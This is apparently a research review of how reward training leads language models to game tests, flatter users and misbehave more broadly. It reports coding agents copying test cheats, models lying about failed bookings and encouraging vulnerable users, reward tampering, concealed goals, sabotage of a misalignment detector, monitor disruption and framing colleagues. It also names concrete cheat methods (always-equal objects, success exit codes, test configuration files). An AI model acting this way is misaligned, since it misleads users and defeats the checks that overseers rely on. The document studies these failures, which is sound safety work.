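The largest change El and Zou report is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Typical errors were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Like the simulated customers, people shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama's, choosing it in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

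Deception did not always rise with the win rate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading although they hardly won more often, and Llama's news posts won more often while becoming more accurate. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase in deception may come from the extra training. Each model also competed only with its own alternative drafts during training. The experiment is good evidence that an audience's approval can reward false claims, much as it can reward flattery, but it doesn't test whether rivals drive each other to lie more and more.

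### Shortcuts copied between coding agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Some agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check had marked each entry in the record as accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

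Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat was followed by cheating in 94% of agents, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The difference was smaller when Vaid prepared the records in advance and varied only the number of cheats in them. One accepted cheat then raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same model, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents didn't always need an example to cheat. Telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat while working alone.

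This is imitation within a session rather than learning by reward, because the models' weights stayed fixed throughout. The effect also faded when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Earlier reward training may have taught the models to try to get their work accepted, but these experiments don't test that.

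Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line told agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that approval matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated, which fits the second explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

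Warnings from honest teammates helped most if they came early. When the record included one cheater's unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, a single planted cheater raised the share of cheats to 30% within four rounds. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

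When reward training teaches one agent to cheat, other agents can copy it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models on documents about how coding tests work, then rewarded them for passing tests that they could manipulate. One of these models learned to add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The researchers then showed its code from other tasks to models that hadn't had this training. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.4%. Code from models trained only on the documents, or only with reward, caused almost no copying.

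The models rank differently in the two studies. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied readily and Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but an older Claude model was among the worst in Hu and colleagues' tests. A low rate can also mean that a model cannot carry out the trick, which may be true of some of the smaller models Hu and colleagues tested.

On hard problems, cheating sometimes continued after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, each learning from the previous one's code, one type of cheat became more common, and the justifications written alongside it became more persuasive. Having either the coding agent or a separate agent review the work reduced the number of cheats that got through, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

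## Flattery and manipulation when people supply the reward

A chatbot can win its raters' approval without helping them, much as a coding agent can pass its tests without fixing the program. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and they can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing one. If their ratings supply the reward, training can make a chatbot both more agreeable and more persuasive. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for affirming what a user believes or has done even when the facts or good judgment weigh against it.

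### From two rated answers to a changed policy

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes two answers to someone who asked whether it was all right to leave a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's model GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

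Suppose that 100 raters compare these answers and 60 prefer the flattering one. By the preference formula described earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model reproduces this split if its scores for the flattering answer (A) and the other answer (B) differ by

r_A − r_B = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

The flattering answer is now worth 0.41 points more, and the score doesn't record why people chose it. Suppose the language model initially gives the flattering answer 30% of the time. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.41/β), or about 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 58.

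| Raters who prefer flattery | Flattering answers before training | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |

A small majority of raters can therefore produce a model that flatters almost every time, even if the model isn't trying to please anyone.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Light training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and less often if they score lower. Under heavier training the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the model agree more often even if agreeing answers score lower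 on average.

The researchers then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they generated several answers to one of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of answers grew, while on the other questions it became rarer. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before, which is the kind of comparison needed to show drift.

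Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the problem should be worst when users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the problem is asking people which answer is better. This is true in the park example, where a million raters who split 60–40 would produce the same gap of 0.41. But the argument is too sweeping, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored the correction higher in most cases.

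### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect the kind of rating that Shapira and colleagues are suspicious of, because users judge their own conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used these ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

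The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company gave no results for the same update without the thumbs data, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

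Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could be released measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward.

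The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

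*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a controlled trial on another chat service, using a reward model that predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a "Love" reaction. The researchers gave this prediction a moderate weight in one version of their chatbot and a large weight in another, then compared both with the existing version on real users. Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively, with the largest increases in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The researchers also saw signs of reward hacking, mainly in the heavily optimised version, which had begun to end conversations unnecessarily. The trial shows that user reactions can change a chatbot's personality, but Love reactions don't prove that the conversations benefited users.

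### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied thumbs-style ratings with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. In each cycle, the model talked to users played by another language model, received a thumbs up or down, and then trained on the conversations and their ratings.

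Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down if the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

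Williams and colleagues had designed the simulated users to approve of these answers, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to give them. The result was more worrying when only 2% of the users in the therapy setting approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everybody else ordinary advice. This earns more reward than treating everyone the same way, which would lose the approval of one group or the other. The model could tell the groups apart from a short description of each user, which suggested that the vulnerable ones were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer suggested gullibility.

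The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

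Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training, even for the model that targeted 2% of users. Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only with certain people. When the researchers let the model reason privately before answering, its reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

No real people took part, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement. Paid raters should be harder to target, since the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. The GPT-4o episode later supported the concern that user ratings can push a deployed model towards agreeing with users, but OpenAI's accounts don't describe the model singling out vulnerable users.

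### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters who want the truth can still reward the wrong answer if they have too little time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid a bonus for every correct judgment.

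The training barely improved correctness, but people approved of the output more often. Approval rose by 6 or 9 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points on programming. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task with one reward model, from 47% to 70% with the other, and from 30% to 48% on programming.

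The judges spent about as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models', so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to write. Training had rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which were chosen to imitate the way people check.

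The reading result is now much less convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the passages. Because the language model could rarely learn the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

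Chandna and his co-authors repeated the training for one of the two reading reward models with the full passages and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way it answered. They didn't repeat the experiments with people. On the programming task, they found that the code had cut short about a third of the problems, but they don't expect this to explain most of that result.

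Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many developers with limited computing power also shorten their training texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated human raters who have no time to read it. That fairly describes some real rating work, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the shortening. Their results are still evidence that models learn to persuade when neither the models nor their graders can find the truth, but this is a narrower finding than their paper's title suggests.

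### Effects of flattery on users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery in personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had ruled against the person asking, and endorsed 47% of actions involving deception, self-harm and other problems. Because the study compared finished models with people, it can't show how much of the flattery came from reward-driven training.

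The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much flattering replies changed participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with disapproving replies.

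| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Repair included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the flattering one. Neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI weakened the effect. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

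Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trained an AI on these ratings would reinforce the flattery that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and a stated intention to return, both measured after a single conversation. It would take a much longer study to find out whether people come to rely on a flattering model over months.

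### How far approval can be trusted

OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The repeated reading experiment supports this view more strongly. Its reward model was trained on ordinary people's preferences between chatbot answers, and training with that reward model made answers much more accurate once it was given the passage. Approval seems to be decent evidence of quality when the person or model giving it has the information needed to judge.

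*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of rating a chatbot without knowing what happens after the conversation. The researchers trained shopping chatbots that could see the details of every product, while customers had to ask. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a simulated customer had made a choice and found out whether the product met their requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. A larger language model supplied both sets of ratings.

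Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. They scored the benefit to a customer as −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest available price.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
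| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Straight after the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although the one trained on immediate ratings left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Customers' first ratings correlated significantly with the benefit they received for the other chatbot, but not for this one. Training on immediate approval had apparently made that approval a less reliable sign of benefit, as Goodhart's law would predict.

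This is the best result for any of the remedies, but it comes from a task whose outcome is a yes-or-no fact that a computer can easily simulate. Simulating whether a friendship survives a quarrel would be much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations will need other versions of the method.

More careful raters may also help. Wen and colleagues trained comparison models on the correct answers, which for the reading task came from several people working without a time limit. Those models became more accurate, and when wrong, they misled people far less often. Such ratings are too expensive to collect for every answer in a large training run. Experts can also check a finished model, as OpenAI's testers did, but that helps only if the company will act on a vague impression even when its metrics look good.

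Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the ratings alone and subtracting a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. In the park example it would be 0.41, the gap between the two answers' rewards, and the model would still flatter 30% of the time, as it did before training. They haven't tested this minimal version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including when an answer agrees by tactfully leaving something out. If that program makes systematic mistakes, training can teach the model to exploit them.

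## How cheating on tasks can spread to unrelated misconduct

Training can reward a chatbot for flattery and a coding agent for faking its tests. Some experiments suggest that such training can also change how a model behaves where cheating isn't rewarded. A model that has learned to fake tests might also lie about its aims or frame a colleague. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

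Betley and colleagues (2025) took finished models such as GPT-4o and trained them further (*fine-tuned* them) on examples of an assistant that answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The models were trained only to imitate examples, so the experiment did not show whether reward could have the same effect.

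### A bad habit as evidence of character

The usual explanation is that a language model first learns to imitate human writing, and so learns to play the many kinds of character found in it, including honest professionals, con artists and the murderous computers of science fiction. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes how this *persona selection model* explains emergent misalignment. If training makes the assistant insert security holes into code, the character that fits best may be malicious or sarcastic, and that character also behaves badly in other conversations.

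A small calculation shows how strong this inference could be, though training doesn't literally perform it. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 99% on an honest character and 1% on an untrustworthy one. Given the chance, the untrustworthy character fakes a test half the time and the honest one 1% of the time. Seeing the assistant fake one test then multiplies the odds of the untrustworthy character by 50:

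new odds = (0.01/0.99) × (0.50/0.01) = 0.505

Its weight rises from 1% to 34%, and a second faked test would take it to 96%.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence for the idea inside the models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared the internal activity of four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. The training strengthened patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened patterns related to safety and to the assistant's identity. By adjusting single patterns, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

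Other researchers interpret the behaviour differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. When fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) regards the effect as ordinary generalisation, in which a model misbehaves most on prompts that it represents internally as similar to its training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an explanation by Wyse and colleagues that does not involve a character, in which the model follows instructions more readily and perceives hostile intent in them. It also reports a result by Su and colleagues that favours the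 character explanation, because training on examples written in a particular character had broader effects than training on examples that were merely wrong.

If the character account is right, a bad act should lead to more unrelated misconduct when it reflects badly on the agent that commits it. Anthropic later tested this prediction in its work on reward hacking. An earlier study had looked only at whether misconduct escalated.

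### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a model trained on a series of tasks that rewarded worse and worse behaviour. The first task rewarded it for echoing the user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then tested the model on a task it had not been trained on, in which it had access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward.

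The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of these it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Adding harmlessness training did not significantly change how often the model tampered. Training the model not to flatter reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

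The researchers made tampering easier by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private space for planning. Anthropic made no claim about the models in public use at the time. Every step in the series was a way of fooling a grader, so the result shows cheating becoming more serious but does not show it spreading to a different kind of misconduct.

### Learning to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks

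MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the wider effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about three ways to cheat on coding tasks. The first is to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so any comparison with the correct answer succeeds. The second is to end the program early with an exit code that signals success. The third is to use a configuration file that interferes with the tests, much like the trick Hu and colleagues saw spreading between agents.

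In some runs, the researchers taught the model about these cheats by putting hints in its prompts. In others, they used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model on invented articles, blog posts and papers so that it learns their content as it would learn facts from the web. The standard set of documents described the cheats without stressing or playing down a connection between cheating and bad character. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked.

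The first stage gave the model shortcuts to try. *Countdown-Code* (2026) suggests that models need little or no such help to learn to cheat. In its experiments, some models found ways to exploit a flawed reward on their own, while others learned to do so only after their earlier training had included a small amount of cheating examples.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained or instructed it to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be better behaved than it was. In one published example, when a user asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to break into Anthropic's servers, then decided to say that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help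 write code for their own study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misaligned models.

The invented documents did not cause the misconduct by themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the model's overall misalignment score rose only after it had also gone through reinforcement learning. Demonstrating drift requires this kind of before-and-after comparison, and including it makes their study the best evidence that rewarding one kind of cheating can lead to broader misconduct.

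The researchers then tried to correct the misalignment with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks, presumably because the feedback came from chats. A tester who only talked to the model would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a version of the experiment in which the model read documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. The misconduct outside the coding tasks disappeared. This strongly supports the character account, because the documents changed what cheating meant to the model without changing its reward for cheating.

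### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested the account by changing the instructions during reinforcement learning. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed or even wanted, then leave out this instruction when they release the model. They want the model to learn "I cheat when I have permission", which doesn't suggest that it is dishonest.

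Prompts that encouraged cheating greatly reduced the other misconduct, although the model still cheated. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating led to far more misconduct than the permissive ones. The earlier calculation, again with invented numbers, gives this ordering if the instruction changes how often an honest character would cheat.

| Instruction during training | Honest character cheats | Untrustworthy character cheats | Weight on the untrustworthy character after one cheat |
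|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating forbidden | 0.1% | 50% | 83% |
| Cheating not mentioned | 1% | 50% | 34% |
| Cheating allowed | 40% | 50% | 1% |

An obedient assistant may well use a shortcut that its instructions permit, so we can infer almost nothing about its character from the cheat. Using a shortcut that the instructions forbid is disobedient as well as dishonest. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompts when training Claude, as a safeguard against hacks that go undetected.

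Another possible explanation for the improvement is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees something like the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found good evidence for this in models that learned by imitation. After inoculation, their models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the inoculation prompt returned. Harmless prompts of a similar form also triggered misbehaviour, as did prompts with the opposite meaning. If only the implied character mattered, an instruction to behave well should not bring out bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts.

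Later work supports this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied two behaviours in two sizes of the model Qwen2.5. Prompts brought a suppressed behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than the wording of the prompts did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as part of the inoculation. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.21 under the default prompt and 0.51 under a prompt containing the word. Prompts about a "sandbox" or a "simulation" also raised it, to 0.38 and 0.43.

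Since anyone can type an English instruction, users may bring the behaviour back by accident or on purpose. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, therefore replaced the instruction with a new token that the developers remove before release. This method worked better than other forms of inoculation and was effective on reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that it leaves the harmful behaviour in the model but that ordinary inputs can't trigger it.

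Inoculation may be safer in Anthropic's setting than in these experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, often with written reasoning, while most of the fine-tuning experiments used answers from other sources. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers usually reduced the misconduct that cues triggered but did not eliminate it. Adding reasoning to answers from other sources also reduced it.

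### When standard tests look clean

Like inoculation, diluting bad training data with good data is a remedy that can hide misconduct. Roughly the same dilution happens when a few flawed tasks slip into a large training run. Dubiński and colleagues tested dilution by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

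The effect was much larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed this code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the standard questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as a string in the programming language Python.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, asked plainly | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
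| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Diluting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data made little difference to GPT-4o. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations afterwards didn't fully remove the problem either. Similarly, Anthropic's model behaved well in chat and badly in programming. A study can therefore miss emergent misalignment by asking its questions in the wrong format.

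### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers couldn't repeat MacDiarmid's experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not published Claude's weights or its training tasks. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026) rebuilt the experiment with public models. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is open, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI had already trained as a finished product. The tasks were programming-contest problems that the models could pass using the same three cheats.

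The researchers described the cheats either in prompts, where they also told the models not to use them, or in about 70,000 invented documents. They later found that a configuration mistake had combined the two methods in a third set of runs. They kept the results of those runs, which included some of the most extreme misconduct.

With the prompts, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often some of the worst-behaved models misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding rewards. The average covers all six tests, and the last two columns show the two tests whose results changed most.

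| Model | Source of knowledge about the cheats | Average of six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
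| Olmo 7B, second run | Both | 14.8% | 3% | 71% |

Misconduct rates vary widely between the six tests behind each average. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the 65% rate of framing a colleague contributes 10.8 of the average's 12.8 points. Two of the tests must have scored about zero in every run shown, because the published results for the other four account for nearly all of each average. A model with a generally untrustworthy character should misbehave more evenly across the tests.

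Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled, and these comparison runs weaken some of the figures further. Olmo 32B clearly showed more misconduct after learning to cheat from the documents than in its comparison run. The result for Olmo 7B was less certain, because the model also drifted towards misconduct in its comparison run. In the runs that combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat, but its misconduct score went down.

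The documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B behave worse even before reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's study. Part of the misconduct in those models may therefore come from the documents about cheating. Inoculation also gave less clear results than in Anthropic's study. Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six versions of the instructions that the researchers tried, and it learned fastest when asked to cheat. The effect on its other behaviour was hard to interpret.

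Another team removed the first stage and gave Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B no documents or hints about cheating. The models trained on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes and discovered the cheats on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one set of tasks that seemed to require a different deception each time, it replaced the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success.

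Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, particularly coding tasks and those where the scoring was obvious, which looks more like reward-seeking than malice. They scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of broader misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training. The team then tried to provoke emergent misalignment by adding a strict warning that cheating was the mark of a broken, unsafe model. Cheating dropped briefly and then rose again, and the misconduct scores hardly changed. This goes against the simple calculation above, in which a cheat that breaks a rule should be especially revealing.

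At least one researcher has said that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking also failed. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Experiment without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own pretrained model | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS |
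| Knowledge of the cheats | Documents or prompts | Documents, prompts or both | Discovered in training |
| Tasks | Anthropic's production coding tasks | Contest problems with three cheats | Varied coding tasks with many cheats |
| Misconduct elsewhere | On all the main tests | Mostly on two tests, and not in every model | Almost none |

Prior knowledge is a plausible cause, since misconduct falls almost to zero when the models receive no description of the cheats. A document about "reward hacking" gives the model a name for its behaviour, one that web text links to dangerous AI. Without that name, a model that stumbles on a way to skip a test may learn only the trick. Anthropic's experiment with documents that broke the link fits this explanation. But both Anthropic and Golechha and colleagues saw some misconduct in runs with prompts and no documents, so the documents can't be essential.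 The prompts might have the same effect by naming the cheats.

The choice of model also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on Betley's insecure code raised its average on the six tests by only about 4 percentage points, so smaller open models may be hard to push into broad misconduct by any method. But Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B became broadly misaligned when the team that gave no hints fine-tuned them on bad examples, so whatever protected them during reinforcement learning did not protect them during this fine-tuning.

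The variety of the tasks may also have mattered. A model with three tricks that always work can learn one general habit of cheating, but one with dozens of different loopholes may learn separate tricks that have little bearing on its character. The team that ran the varied tasks suggested this explanation, and acknowledged that they came up with it after seeing the results. Their training may also have been too short or too weak.

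Some of the disagreement could come from the tests. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original grading instructions, which suited Claude, counted it as misconduct when small models wrote gibberish or misread a question. They switched to a stricter grader that counted only clear ill intent, which makes their positive results more credible. Tests can also miss misconduct. Dubiński's Python example shows that a model can look harmless until a prompt resembles its training, and six fixed tests can't cover every such cue. In a small experiment by Golechha and colleagues, one cheating model behaved better when the prompt suggested it was being evaluated, and this helped more than telling it to behave well. They tested only two models this way and are not confident in the effect.

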